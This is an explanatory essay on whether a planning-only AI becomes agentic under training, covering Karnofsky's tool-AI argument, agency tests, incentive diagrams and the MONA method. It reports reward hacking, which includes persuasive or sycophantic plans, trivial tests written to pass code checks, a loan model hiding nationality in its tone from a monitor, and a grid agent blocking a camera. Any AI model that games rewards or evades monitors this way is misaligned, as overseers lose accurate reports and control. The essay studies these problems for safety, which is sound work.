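# Whether an AI that plans but is not allowed to act stays that way under training

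## What it means for an AI to plan without acting

A planning-only AI makes plans but leaves other people to carry them out. It might draft a timetable, a drug-testing programme or a business strategy, which people then decide whether to follow. AI safety researchers have discussed such designs for well over a decade. Much of their worry is about systems that pursue a goal by acting in the world faster than anyone can check them. If a system has no means of acting, a person can reject each plan before it takes effect.

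In such a system, the *planner* produces plans but has no means of its own to carry them out. The *executor* carries them out, and may be staff, ordinary software or another AI model. The two are easy to separate on a diagram, but the diagram does not show how training will affect that separation. Developers today usually train a planner rather than write it by hand, which means that an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the program until it scores better on some measure. People have also meant quite different things by calling the separation "stable" or "unstable".

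### One request, from goal to executor

An imaginary hospital has 4,000 people waiting for hip and knee operations. A manager asks the hospital's planner for ways to shorten the list within six months for no more than £500,000.

The request supplies the *goal*, which must be something a computer can calculate. Here it is the number of names on the list six months from now, with a limit on spending. The *world model* predicts what would happen if the hospital took a given step. From surgeons' rosters, referral rates and past results, it predicts that the list will grow to 4,200 if nothing changes. A *search* generates candidate plans and runs each one through the world model, and *scoring* ranks the predicted results by how well they meet the goal.

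| Candidate plan | Predicted list after six months | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 4,200 | £0 |
| Telephone everyone on the list and remove those who no longer need surgery | 3,700 | £40,000 |
| Operate on Saturdays | 3,500 | £450,000 |
| Send 900 patients to a private clinic | 3,300 | £1,400,000 |
| Tell family doctors to refer only the most severe cases | 3,100 | £10,000 |

The private clinic plan exceeds the spending limit. Restricting referrals ranks first, although it adds no operations, because people in pain never join the list. The *display* shows the manager this ranking, along with the steps and side effects that the world model predicts for each plan. The manager sees that the 1,100 missing names are patients who were never referred, adds a condition that doctors must go on referring as they do now, and runs the request again. This time Saturday operating ranks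 first. Managers then negotiate weekend pay with the nurses and rewrite the rosters, so the hospital's own staff are the executor, and the software sends no letters and books no operating theatres.

A bad plan ranked first but did no harm, which illustrates the case for the design. But this worked only because the display showed the manager how the list would shrink.

### Karnofsky's two steps

The best-known argument for building AI this way comes from Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. An early version appears in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), an exchange of emails with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who co-founded Skype. The two were discussing the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that worked on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across the board. Karnofsky saw no reason why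 a computer that could calculate the results of different actions should not simply report them, and wrote out a short program to show what he meant. The program turns the user's request into a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number. It then goes through a fixed list of actions, predicts the outcome of each from a fixed body of data, keeps whichever action scores highest, and reports it. In symbols, it finds

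$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} \; U(f(a, D))$$

where *A* is the list of actions, *D* the data, *f* the prediction function and *U* the utility function. Only *f*, on Karnofsky's account, would need to do anything beyond the reach of existing people and computers. Tallinn named the same function as the part to worry about, since a prediction powerful enough to be useful might have side effects of its own, such as drawing in more computing resources.

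Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 11 May 2012, reduces the program of a tool or an agent to two steps. Both first calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given the existing data. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely intermediate outcomes and the other actions that scored well, while the agent executes the action.

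Karnofsky's model for the tool was Google Maps, which compares several routes, scores them by distance and likely traffic, and shows the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Nothing in the software rewards getting the driver to comply, so it has no incentive to deceive, and Karnofsky called it a "category error" to describe such a program as wanting something. He also noted that some programs can either act or only advise. IBM's Watson answered aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead just list its top candidate answers with their scores.

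Karnofsky's argument explicitly assumes that the calculating step is "separable (by the programmers) as a distinct step", so that they can attach a display to it in place of an execute command. He believed this was true of most or all software at the time. He also suspected, without high confidence, that intelligence inherently involves considering actions and scoring them before executing any. He answered the objection that a good planner would have to go out and gather data by saying that the tool takes its data as fixed. If more data would help, the tool can print a recommendation to collect some, with reasons, and people can automate narrow kinds of collection once tests have shown them to be safe.

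In the emails with Tallinn, he agreed that such a program would be "enormously dangerous", because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted. He thought the danger would come from the user, and claimed only that the program itself would not deceive or manoeuvre against the person reading the screen.

### What training does

That premise depends heavily on the words "by the programmers". Programmers wrote the steps of a 2012 route finder, but most planners now are *language models*, which are *neural networks* that read and write text. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which are set by training instead of anyone writing the program's steps.

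In *supervised training*, a network learns from examples labeled with the right answers. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which argues against Karnofsky's position, describes a network that learns from chemical structures, each labeled by whether it proved to be a useful drug. The network predicts a label, and the training algorithm compares the prediction with the actual label and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the network can sort new compounds, and doctors run the actual trials. The hospital could train its world model the same way, using old rosters and referral figures as the examples and the later length of the list as the label.

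In *reinforcement learning*, the network has no right answer to copy. It produces an output, a person or a program gives that output a number called the *reward*, and the training algorithm shifts the parameters to make high-reward outputs more likely. The reward only determines which way the parameters move. The name is misleading because it suggests a treat that the system receives and enjoys.

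The hospital could reward plans in two ways. In *outcome-based training*, it would wait six months after staff carried out a plan, count the names on the list, and reward the plan based on the result. In *approval-based training*, senior managers would grade each plan before anyone acted on it. In both cases the reward applies to the whole text on the screen, including the choice of plan, the wording, and what the text leaves out. Karnofsky's tool ended with a plain summary step that a programmer wrote and that the search for a high score did not affect. The owners of a trained planner can still withhold the means of carrying out its plans, but they cannot open the network and confirm that the summary is separate from the calculation.

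### Tools, oracles and agents

If reading the code does not settle what kind of system a planner is, the definitions need to be precise. A *tool AI* computes and displays options for a person, who decides and acts. An *oracle* is an AI that only answers questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) is the standard treatment of oracles. An *agent* is a system that chooses its outputs for their effects, and would choose differently if the effects were different.

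These categories overlap because "oracle" describes the channel through which a system can affect the world, while "agent" describes how it chooses what to send through that channel. Katja Grace's 2014 reading guide *Superintelligence 15*, which summarises a chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, notes that an oracle could be a tool that isn't an agent, or a rational agent that can act only through its answers. Bostrom's chapter adds *genies*, which carry out a command and then wait for another, and *sovereigns*, which pursue long-range objectives on their own. Karnofsky had the agent-like sort of oracle in mind when he complained that the Singularity Institute always pictured an unfriendly AI "trapped in a box". The hospital's planner is an oracle because of its channel, but nobody can tell from the screen whether it is a tool or an agent.

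The same point reconciles two claims in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report on the risk that AI systems take power from people. Carlsmith reserves the term "agentic planning" for systems that make *and execute* plans in pursuit of objectives. A language model that continues the words "The following is a statement of an excellent business plan" does not qualify merely by producing a plan, yet systems that can only answer questions may qualify. These claims are consistent if an answer counts as an output like any other. A question-answering system would then qualify if it selected its answers in order to bring something about, which the language model in the example does not do with its text.

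Engineers use "agent" more loosely. *Beyond AI as Assistants* (2026), a paper on automating research in cosmology, describes an agent as a language model together with the context it receives and the software tools it can use. By that standard, the hospital's planner becomes an agent once it can look up theatre bookings. That label may be sensible for a software team, but it doesn't explain much about how the planner chooses its words. Other definitions treat agency as a matter of degree. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria, includes graded scales for purpose, foresight, volition and commitment over time.

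Some critics reject the label altogether. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) argues that AI systems get their "intentions" from outside, so they remain tools without meaningful agency, and that talk of independent agents draws attention away from the companies responsible. The worry about responsibility is fair. But where a system's purpose comes from does not determine whether its outputs will change when their effects change, which is what a manager reading the planner's advice needs to know.

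### A test for agency

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into an experiment. It defines an agent as something that would change its *policy*, the rule that takes it from what it observes to what it does, if its actions had different effects. A firm is an agent because it sets its price to make a profit and would set another price if it learned that customers had become fussier. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may be useful for blocking water, but it is not an agent because it would not grow if the pipe widened.

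The worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese lies in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it aimed with probability 0.75 and slides the opposite way otherwise. Aiming right therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and aiming left with probability 0.30. If the probability that the cheese is on the right drops to 0.1, these two figures swap, and a mouse that learns this over repeated trials starts aiming left. As a further check, the experimenter can cut the link between the mouse's choice and all its effects. If the mouse then stops responding to the position of the cheese, it was responding for the sake of those effects.

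A variation on the experiment shows what a system is aiming for. The mouse cares about its position only because position leads to cheese, so once the experimenter makes the cheese independent of position, changes in the ice stop mattering to the mouse. A similar experiment on the hospital's planner could distinguish a planner that aims for a manager's approval from one that aims for a shorter list.

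If a thermostat's heater is rewired to cool the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so it fails the test of adapting when the effects of its actions change. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, and Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. They treat reinforcement learning the same way. The training process adapts to changed effects, but the finished policy, with its parameters frozen, generally does not. However, a frozen language model can read in its instructions that the effects of its answers have changed, and answer differently. Freezing the parameters of such a planner does not settle whether it is an agent.

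A route finder shows a different road when a bridge closes, but it is applying the same rule to new traffic data. It is more informative to change how drivers respond to the display. Suppose they always take the second route listed. An ordinary route finder would still list the best route first, whereas an agent that aimed to make journeys quick would list it second. Gwern points out that drivers who follow such directions change the traffic for everyone, sometimes for the worse. The display therefore has effects, but the route finder would be an agent only if it chose what to display because of them.

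Suppose the hospital's managers grow tired of controversy and start rejecting any plan that contains the word "referrals". One version of the planner scores each plan by what would happen if staff carried it out, so the managers' new habit doesn't affect the score, and the plan to restrict referrals still appears under its own name. Another version scores each possible *text* by what would happen if it appeared on the screen, so it drops the word and offers a "pathway review" with the same contents. The first version searches only over actions the hospital might take, as Karnofsky's loop did, while the second searches over reports the program might print. Both versions can only display text on a screen, and they might have produced identical advice for years before the managers' habits changed.

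The test is limited in practice because the experimenter must be able to alter the effects and make the system aware of the alteration. The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes, and it can depend on how the system was developed, which no diagram of the finished system shows. Tom Everitt and colleagues had suggested that a system recommending news or videos should be scored on the clicks *predicted* by a model of the user, so that it would gain nothing by changing the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues found that this depends on where the model of the user came from. If developers fitted it to past data on how people reacted to recommendations, a change in how people react changes the predictions and therefore the recommendations, so the system is again adapting to its own influence on people. A hospital that grades plans with software fitted to managers' past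 reactions should expect the same problem.

### Four meanings of "stable"

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that "tools naturally evolve toward agency" because hard tasks call for systems that can adapt their plans as circumstances change. In 2011 Tallinn wrote of the "inherent instability" of a system that only answers questions, because anyone could connect it to a small program that acts on the answers. Gwern calls the use of tool AIs a "highly unstable equilibrium" because people who use agents will outcompete people who do not. The first claim is about what tasks require, the second about how easily someone can add the ability to act, and the third about competition. *Superintelligence 15* came closer to separating these issues by asking how likely each kind of AI is to turn into another, how likely an attempt to build one is to produce another, and which would win if all were available.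 For a planner under training there are four separate questions, and a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the others.

Does training turn the planner into an agent? In the hospital example, this would mean that the screen and the staff stay the same, but the planner goes from choosing its text by scoring plans to choosing it by scoring the effect of displaying each plan. *How the training signal can turn a planner into an agent* tests whether this happens under the rewards that trainers choose. *How predictions can come to steer what they predict* and *Whether goals can form inside the planner* test two ways it could happen without anyone choosing it, and *Training a predictor that has no stake in the effects of its answers* examines a method for preventing it.

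A planner could also remain unchanged but write a single plan that creates an agent when people follow it. Suppose the top-ranked plan is for the hospital to install a booking program that reschedules surgeons on its own authority and keeps adjusting itself to shorten the list. Once staff have followed the plan, the hospital has an agent that is separate from the planner. *Why a plan can be dangerous even if the planner never acts* discusses this possibility, along with Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky and his later debate with Richard Ngo.

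When a planner is used repeatedly, it and its executor may amount to one agent, even if the planner alone would fail the test. For example, staff might carry out Monday's step, type in the results, and receive Tuesday's step. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar case from reinforcement learning, in which a "critic" estimates the reward for each action and an "actor" follows the critic's advice. The actor alone does not respond to changes in how its actions affect the world. An analyst who models the critic as the only agent will conclude that the system is not trying to influence the world, although the pair is. *Why long plans need feedback from the world* and *Why a planner gains from seeking information* examine whether the same is true of planners and their executors.

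Finally, people may remove the restriction themselves. Tallinn's example was a "master" program that repeatedly queries an oracle about which packets of data to send over the internet to lower the oxygen content of the atmosphere. Karnofsky answered that Google Maps does not drive a car unless someone connects the car to it, which he thought "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". A year later he was recommending the tool as the default picture of how AGI would work. *How planners are connected to action in practice* compares that forecast with what developers later built.

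## How the training signal can turn a planner into an agent

Whether training turns the hospital's planner into an agent depends largely on what the reward measures. A planner is stable here if it still chooses plans on their merits after training, regardless of what its readers find convincing.

### Three signals for one planner

Suppose the hospital starts with a general-purpose language model and has to teach it to write plans for shortening waiting lists. The simplest method is imitation. The hospital collects plans that experienced managers wrote and trains the network to reproduce them, by lowering

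$$L(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(p \mid u)$$

for each request *u* and written plan *p*. Here $\pi_\theta(p \mid u)$ is the probability that a network with parameters *θ* answers request *u* with plan *p*. Nothing that happens after a plan reaches the screen can change this number. The planner may pick up persuasive habits from managers who had them, but it gets no extra credit for a phrase that wins the staff over.

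That holds only if nobody selects the examples by their results. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish*, first trained their planner, EAGLET, to imitate plans written by a larger language model. They discarded any plan that lowered the score of either of two test executors, so the executors' scores had already shaped what the planner learned to copy.

The other two methods reward the planner's own plans, one according to the senior managers' ratings and the other according to what happens to the list. For simplicity, the outcome-based reward is 1 if the list reaches its target within six months and 0 otherwise. This reward depends partly on how the staff react to the plan, and a short derivation shows how that affects the planner's role.

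### The plan as an action

Let *e* stand for everything that happens once the plan is on the screen: each step $a_t$ that the staff take and each result $o_t$ that comes back. Its probability is

$$P(e \mid u, p) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \varepsilon(a_t \mid u, p, h_{t-1}) \; w(o_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_t)$$

where $h_{t-1}$ is the history so far, *ε* describes how the staff behave and *w* describes how the hospital responds to what they do. If *r(e)* is the reward, the average reward for plan *p* is

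$$Q(p) = \sum_e P(e \mid u, p)\, r(e)$$

and outcome-based training tries to maximise

$$J(\theta) = \sum_p \pi_\theta(p \mid u)\, Q(p).$$

To improve *J*, the training algorithm needs to know how it changes with *θ*. The parameters appear only in $\pi_\theta$, because neither the staff nor the hospital runs on the planner's network. The derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, so

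$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_p Q(p)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(p \mid u) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(e)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(p \mid u) \,\big].$$

A *policy gradient* algorithm makes each plan that the planner tries more probable in proportion to the reward it earned. Most of these algorithms first subtract an average reward, so that plans with below-average rewards become less probable.

The formula would be the same for a robot, with a motor command in place of *p* and the behaviour of the motors and the floor in place of *e*. Formally, then, the plan is the action, and the staff are part of the environment, along with the rosters and the patients. The term *ε* covers whether the staff read the plan, believe it and carry it out, and the algorithm treats all of this as it would treat friction. Si and colleagues also write the probability of a run as the planner's probability of producing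 the plan multiplied by the executor's probability of taking each step.

A planner with no means of acting can receive exactly the same training as a system that acts. What it learns depends on which plans receive the most reward.

### A sound plan and a persuasive one

The planner might have to choose between two plans. The sound plan, S, reaches the target 70% of the time when staff follow it, but they follow it only half the time because it is dull and demanding. The persuasive plan, P, reaches the target 60% of the time when staff follow it, and they follow it 90% of the time. A plan that staff ignore counts as a failure.

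| Plan | Success if followed | Followed | Score on quality alone | Score on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, the sound plan | 70% | 50% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| P, the persuasive plan | 60% | 90% | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| S rewritten in P's style | 70% | 90% | 0.70 | 0.63 |

If the planner starts out writing S and P equally often, the policy gradient on the log-odds of P is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.54 − 0.35) = 0.0475, so outcome-based training makes P more common. A reward for quality alone gives 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.60 − 0.70) = −0.025, which makes P less common. Even if P were much less persuasive, it would get more reward than S under outcome-based training if staff followed P more than 58% of the time and S half the time.

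The result depends on what happens when staff ignore the plan. If they reach the target anyway with probability *b*, the scores become 0.35 + 0.5*b* for S and 0.54 + 0.1*b* for P, and S again scores higher than P when *b* exceeds 0.475. Persuasion therefore raises the score most when people can achieve little without a plan.

P shortens the list more often, and nothing is wrong with it in this example if the reward captures everything the hospital cares about. But the case for a planning-only design was that people can reject a plan, and outcome-based training treats each rejection as a loss to reduce. The algorithm also cannot distinguish a plan that staff follow because it is clear from one they follow because it leaves out the drawbacks. The third row makes this worse in one respect, because the highest-reward plan combines good content with persuasive wording. A hospital that checked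 only whether its plans were improving would see better plans and could miss the persuasion.

Under Kenton and colleagues' test, the planner *together with its training* is now an agent. If the staff began to follow every plan, continued training would move the planner from P back to S, because the effects of its text had changed. A copy that was no longer being trained would keep writing P. But the hospital might train the planner on requests from many wards, each with a note on how sceptical its staff are. Training would then reward a network that reads the note and writes S for compliant wards and P for sceptical ones. Even after training stopped, that network would change its text when told that its readers had changed.

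### Reviewers respond to wording too

Approval-based training takes the staff's reaction out of the reward, because reviewers rate each plan before anyone acts on it. If they judge quality perfectly, they give S 0.70 and P 0.60, and training favours S. But style can sway reviewers too. If P's confident style raises its rating by more than 0.10, for example to 0.75, training favours P, and the planner learns to persuade the reviewers instead of the staff.

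Something like this already happens with chatbots. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) counts sycophancy, in which a model trained on human ratings tells people what they probably want to hear, as *reward hacking*. This means earning a high reward through behaviour that the designer would not want if they understood it.

It can help to rate something that leaves less room for style. In *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers*, Li, Hu and Wang (2025) trained a model to choose which searches and calculations to run before another model wrote the answer. This planner ran the tools itself, so it was not a planning-only system. Its reward came from a language model that checked whether the sequence of tool calls was complete, without checking the final answer. On 925 human-labelled runs, a language-model judge agreed with the labels 74.6% of the time when it assessed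 the tool calls and 65.3% when it assessed the answers. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the tool-call reward matched the reference answer on 51.6% of a set of hard Chinese questions, compared with 45.2% for a model trained on final answers.

This fits the idea that a list of actions gives a judge fewer chances to be misled than finished prose does, though Li and colleagues did not test for persuasion. The judge is still wrong about a quarter of the time, and reinforcement learning will reward whatever the judge wrongly approves.

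### Trust in a causal influence diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows how to find such incentives without knowing any of the probabilities. It uses a *causal influence diagram*, in which arrows between variables show what affects what and never form a loop. One variable is the decision, and at least one is the utility that the decision-maker maximises. For the hospital, the decision is which plan to display, and the utility is the reward in training.

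| Training | Paths from the plan to the reward | Whose trust lies on a path? |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | plan → match with the written example | nobody's |
| Approval, wording has no influence | plan → content → rating | nobody's |
| Approval, wording has influence | plan → content → rating; plan → reviewer's trust → rating | the reviewer's |
| Outcomes | plan → content → result; plan → staff's trust → plan followed → result | the staff's |

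An *instrumental control incentive* exists on a variable when the decision-maker gains by using its decision to influence that variable. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive on a variable *X* if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision to a utility that passes through *X*:

$$D \rightarrow \cdots \rightarrow X \rightarrow \cdots \rightarrow U.$$

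Trust meets this condition in the last two rows of the table. In the first two rows, the plan may still change how much people trust it, but that change never affects the reward.

Formally, the incentive is present if expected utility would change when *X* is set to the value it would have had under some other decision, with the best available decision and everything else held fixed. With S and P as the only choices, P is the best plan under outcome-based training and scores 0.54. If the staff trusted P only as much as they trust S, they would follow it half the time and it would score 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Much of P's advantage therefore comes from the staff's trust. Under a reward for quality alone, S is the best plan and scores 0.70 however much the staff trust it.

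The theorem says only that an incentive is possible given the arrows. As Everitt and colleagues point out, it cannot compare the strength of two incentives, and an analyst who leaves out an arrow will get the wrong answer. It also describes optimal decisions, while a trained network may never discover the persuasive plan. (The same diagrams show when a decision-maker gains by *learning* a variable before it chooses, which *Why a planner gains from seeking information* takes up.)

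### Planners trained through executors

Several recent projects train a planner by its effect on an executor, with a second language model in place of the staff. Si and colleagues did this with EAGLET after the imitation stage. They used two executors built from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one of which had extra training on the tasks. Each executor attempted each task with EAGLET's plan and again without it. The plan earned nothing from an executor unless it raised that executor's score. If it did, it earned

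$$(1 + \alpha)^{\,n-m}$$

where *n* is the number of steps the executor took without the plan, *m* is the number it took with the plan, and *α* was 0.2. A successful plan that cut a run from twelve steps to ten therefore earned 1.2² = 1.44. EAGLET's reward was the sum over both executors plus a point for correct formatting. The executors' parameters stayed fixed throughout.

The tasks were simulated science experiments, text-based household chores, and online shopping. Averaged over the test sets, EAGLET's plans raised the weaker Llama executor's score from 39.5 to 59.4 out of 100, GPT-4.1's from 75.5 to 82.2, and GPT-5's from 84.5 to 88.1. On the household chores, GPT-4.1 scored 75.5 with no plan, 79.6 with plans from a planner trained only through the imitation stage, and 84.0 once the planner had also gone through the outcome-based stage.

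*Memory Intelligence Agent* (MIA; Qiao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses a planner to write the search plan and an executor to search for information and answer questions. Qiao and colleagues first trained the executor to follow plans, then froze it and trained the planner. The correctness of the executor's final answer made up 70% of the planner's reward, and the correctness of its first answer, before any revision, made up 20%. The remaining 10% was for correct formatting and sensible decisions about when to revise. The planner's reward rose more slowly than the executor's had, which Qiao and colleagues attributed to the planner getting its feedback indirectly, through the executor.

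MIA's developers tested it on eleven sets of questions, seven with images and four with text only. The trained planner, with 8 billion parameters, beat an untrained one with 32 billion by 2.4 points on the image questions and 1.7 on the text questions. The developers also let the planner's parameters keep changing during use, which added another 3.2 and 2.6 points respectively. With GPT-5.4 as the executor, the system gained 8.9 points on one image set and 6.4 on one text set. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gains were under two points.

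*PilotRL* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a single model as both planner and executor, in three stages. The first stage rewarded the model for following plans, and the second added a rating of the plans it wrote. The third dropped that rating and rewarded only correct formatting and success on the whole task. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way averaged 70.4 out of 100 across six sets of tasks, up from 41.7 before training, when it chose one step at a time. With ordinary reinforcement learning and no global plan, it averaged 63.3.

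When Lu and colleagues trained the planner and the executor as two models instead of one, scores fell by 2.7 to 4.9 points, depending on the starting model. A developer who cares only about the benchmark therefore has a reason to merge the two. It is uncertain how strong that reason is, because the same language model, DeepSeek-V3, simulated the environment during training, rated the plans and graded the final tests. Some of PilotRL's gains could come from learning to produce text that DeepSeek-V3 rates highly.

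These results show that a planner can learn from rewards based on the outcomes of an executor's actions. They are weaker evidence that the planners have become agents, because a plan that was only more accurate would earn the same rewards as one worded to suit the executor. EAGLET's plans also improved the performance of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, which were not used in its training, so EAGLET cannot have learned only the quirks of the two executors it was trained with.

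There are some signs that a plan's effect depends on the executor reading it. EAGLET's plans brought GPT-4.1 to 84.0 on the household chores when the researchers put them in the task instructions, but to 82.4 when they put them among the observations from the environment. The gap is small, but it reflects how the executor took the plan. One of the three parts of PilotRL's plan rating was how easily the executor could follow the plan, judged partly by whether it did. When the third stage removed the rating, the measured quality of the plans dipped, then rose again. Lu and colleagues suspect that the planner was adjusting to what its executor could do. The recovery suggests that the adjustment did not lower the plans' quality much, at least in this case.

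The systems also differ in what information the finished planner gets about its executor. EAGLET's planner receives only the task, so a frozen copy cannot adapt its plans to a particular executor. MIA's planner also receives summaries of earlier successes and failures and a report from the executor, so it has information it could use to adapt. Its parameters also keep changing in use, so it no longer helps to distinguish the finished planner from the process that trained it. If the executor began to respond differently to certain plans, the planner's later updates would reflect that. A proper test would change only how the executor responds to plans and check whether the planner adapts its plans to match.

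Both MIA and PilotRL begin by training the executor to follow the plan. In the hospital example, if staff followed every plan, the outcome scores would be 0.70 for S and 0.60 for P, so outcome-based training would favour the sound plan. An obedient executor removes the reward for persuasion, but also the executor's chance to refuse a bad plan, which for many people was the point of having a separate executor.

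### Rewarding one step at a time

Persuasion becomes harder to spot when a planner writes many plans in a row and an early plan can affect how people judge later ones. Suppose reviewers rate an honest plan on Monday 0.7 and Tuesday's plan 0.6, for a total of 1.3. If Monday's plan instead moves the hospital's auditors to other work, reviewers rate it only 0.6, but without audit figures they rate Tuesday's plan 0.9, for a total of 1.5. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the total, so it favours moving the auditors, even if no reviewer notices the connection.

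Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, call this *multi-step* reward hacking, and propose a training method to prevent it: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action *a* in situation $s_i$ that maximises

$$r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\Big]$$

where *γ* is a discount on later rewards. MONA drops the sum over the future and puts an overseer's judgement in its place:

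$$r^{I}(s_i, a) + r^{A}(s_i, a).$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the approval, which is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The optimisation is short-sighted, but the overseer can consider any later effects they foresee when giving approval. In the hospital example, Monday's plan would earn only Monday's rating, so a plan rated 0.7 would beat one rated 0.6. The reviewers do not need to know how moving the auditors would affect their judgement on Tuesday.

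Farquhar and colleagues use the path condition from *Agent Incentives* to prove that a system under ordinary reinforcement learning can have a control incentive on every later state and reward, while a MONA system can have one only on the immediate state and the current step's reward. That reward includes the approval, so the MONA system still has an incentive to impress the person who gives it.

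MONA was tested in three settings. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, and then poor code that passed them. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward, but its code did better on thorough tests that the model had never seen.

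The second setting resembles the relationship between a planner and its reader. A model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced a model that never mentioned nationality but conveyed it through tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances neutrally but expressed more doubt about the same finances when the applicant was English, and the loan decision responded to the difference. When the researchers switched the nationality and kept everything else the same, the model's performance collapsed. The model trained with MONA reached about the best score possible without nationality, and the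 switch had no effect on it.

The monitor made little difference. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still used tone. They think the original model already tended not to mention nationality, and that this tendency influenced what it learned in training.

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which a simulated agent should push one box into a hole while a camera watches. An agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures from the MONA team's released data on neural-network agents. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of runs and did the intended task in 7.7%. With MONA, it blocked the camera in no runs and did the intended task in 99.9%.

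MONA cannot learn a good strategy that the overseer fails to recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which baffled expert players until the game was over. An overseer rating that move in advance would probably have rejected it. In principle, this limitation need not hurt performance much. If the approval equals the future reward that the best possible policy would earn, MONA finds the best policy. If it equals the future reward that an expert would earn, MONA does at least as well as the expert, because it can improve on the expert's choice at each step. Real overseers meet neither condition. In January 2025 the MONA team advised against using the method on the AI systems of that time, arguing that developers could still detect and patch most reward hacking.

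### When the approver is wrong or learns from results

MONA tolerates some kinds of error in the approval. In Camera Dropbox, random noise made the agent less reliable at its task, but with a slightly longer optimisation horizon it could still do well without blocking the camera. A consistent weakness in the approver is a bigger problem, because MONA doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step. If reviewers always overrate confident prose, a planner can exploit this within a single plan. In the programming task, a model could look at its own tests and write code that just returns the expected answers.

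How well MONA protects against this in planners depends heavily on the size of a step. MONA treats everything between one rating and the next as a single step, so a six-month plan that managers approve once gets no protection. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. A hospital could do that by approving the plan one week at a time, but this would require many more ratings.

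Few organisations can afford expert ratings for every plan in a training run, so most would train a second model to imitate the experts. Heath tried this in Camera Dropbox using two simple classifiers, one to estimate the chance of intended behaviour and the other to estimate the chance of hacking. The reward was the difference between the two estimates. In the best run the agent never blocked the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, against roughly a million in the original experiments, and most settings had only one run. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The result leaves open whether a learned approver would prevent hacking under full training.

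One proposal for reducing sycophancy is to show raters the simulated consequences of an answer before they rate it, so that they are less drawn to pleasant but useless answers. Farquhar and colleagues argue that this replaces a single-step problem with a multi-step one. They also list ways to produce the approval used in training, from safest to least safe.

| How the approver forms a rating | What can still go wrong |
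|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves from here | They reject good steps that they could not follow up |
| Predicts how useful the step is, given that the AI will continue | The case for the step can mislead them |
| Asks a better predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a hack and price it in as success |
| Finishes the task in a simulator and scores the result | The step can nudge them into completing a hack |
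| Lets the AI finish the task in a simulator | Most of the hacks of ordinary reinforcement learning return |
| Lets the AI finish the task in the real world | The method is now ordinary reinforcement learning |

In the loan task, they tested something close to the fourth row. A frozen copy of a model read the rewritten application and made the decision, and the quality of that decision served as the approval for the rewriting. Although the writer was still optimising only one step, it soon learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the tone of the text, and the frozen reader acted on it without being told to.

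EAGLET and MIA also train a writer on how well a frozen reader performs. Their tasks gave the planner no secret worth passing on, so the loan result does not show that their planners would pass one on. But the loan result, in which the writer could affect the decision only through its text, is the clearest evidence so far that this kind of training can teach a model to choose its wording for the effect on whoever acts on it.

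People who approve plans also learn from results over time, even if nobody shows them the result of the plan they are rating. Suppose that over two years the hospital's reviewers see plans like P succeed 54% of the time and plans like S succeed 35% of the time. They may start to rate such plans accordingly. Every rating would still come before anyone acted, but the ratings would now bring the staff's preference for persuasive plans back into training. A stricter rule would prevent this by never letting the effects of a model's own answers influence which model developers select. *Training a predictor that has no stake in the effects of its answers* examines that rule.

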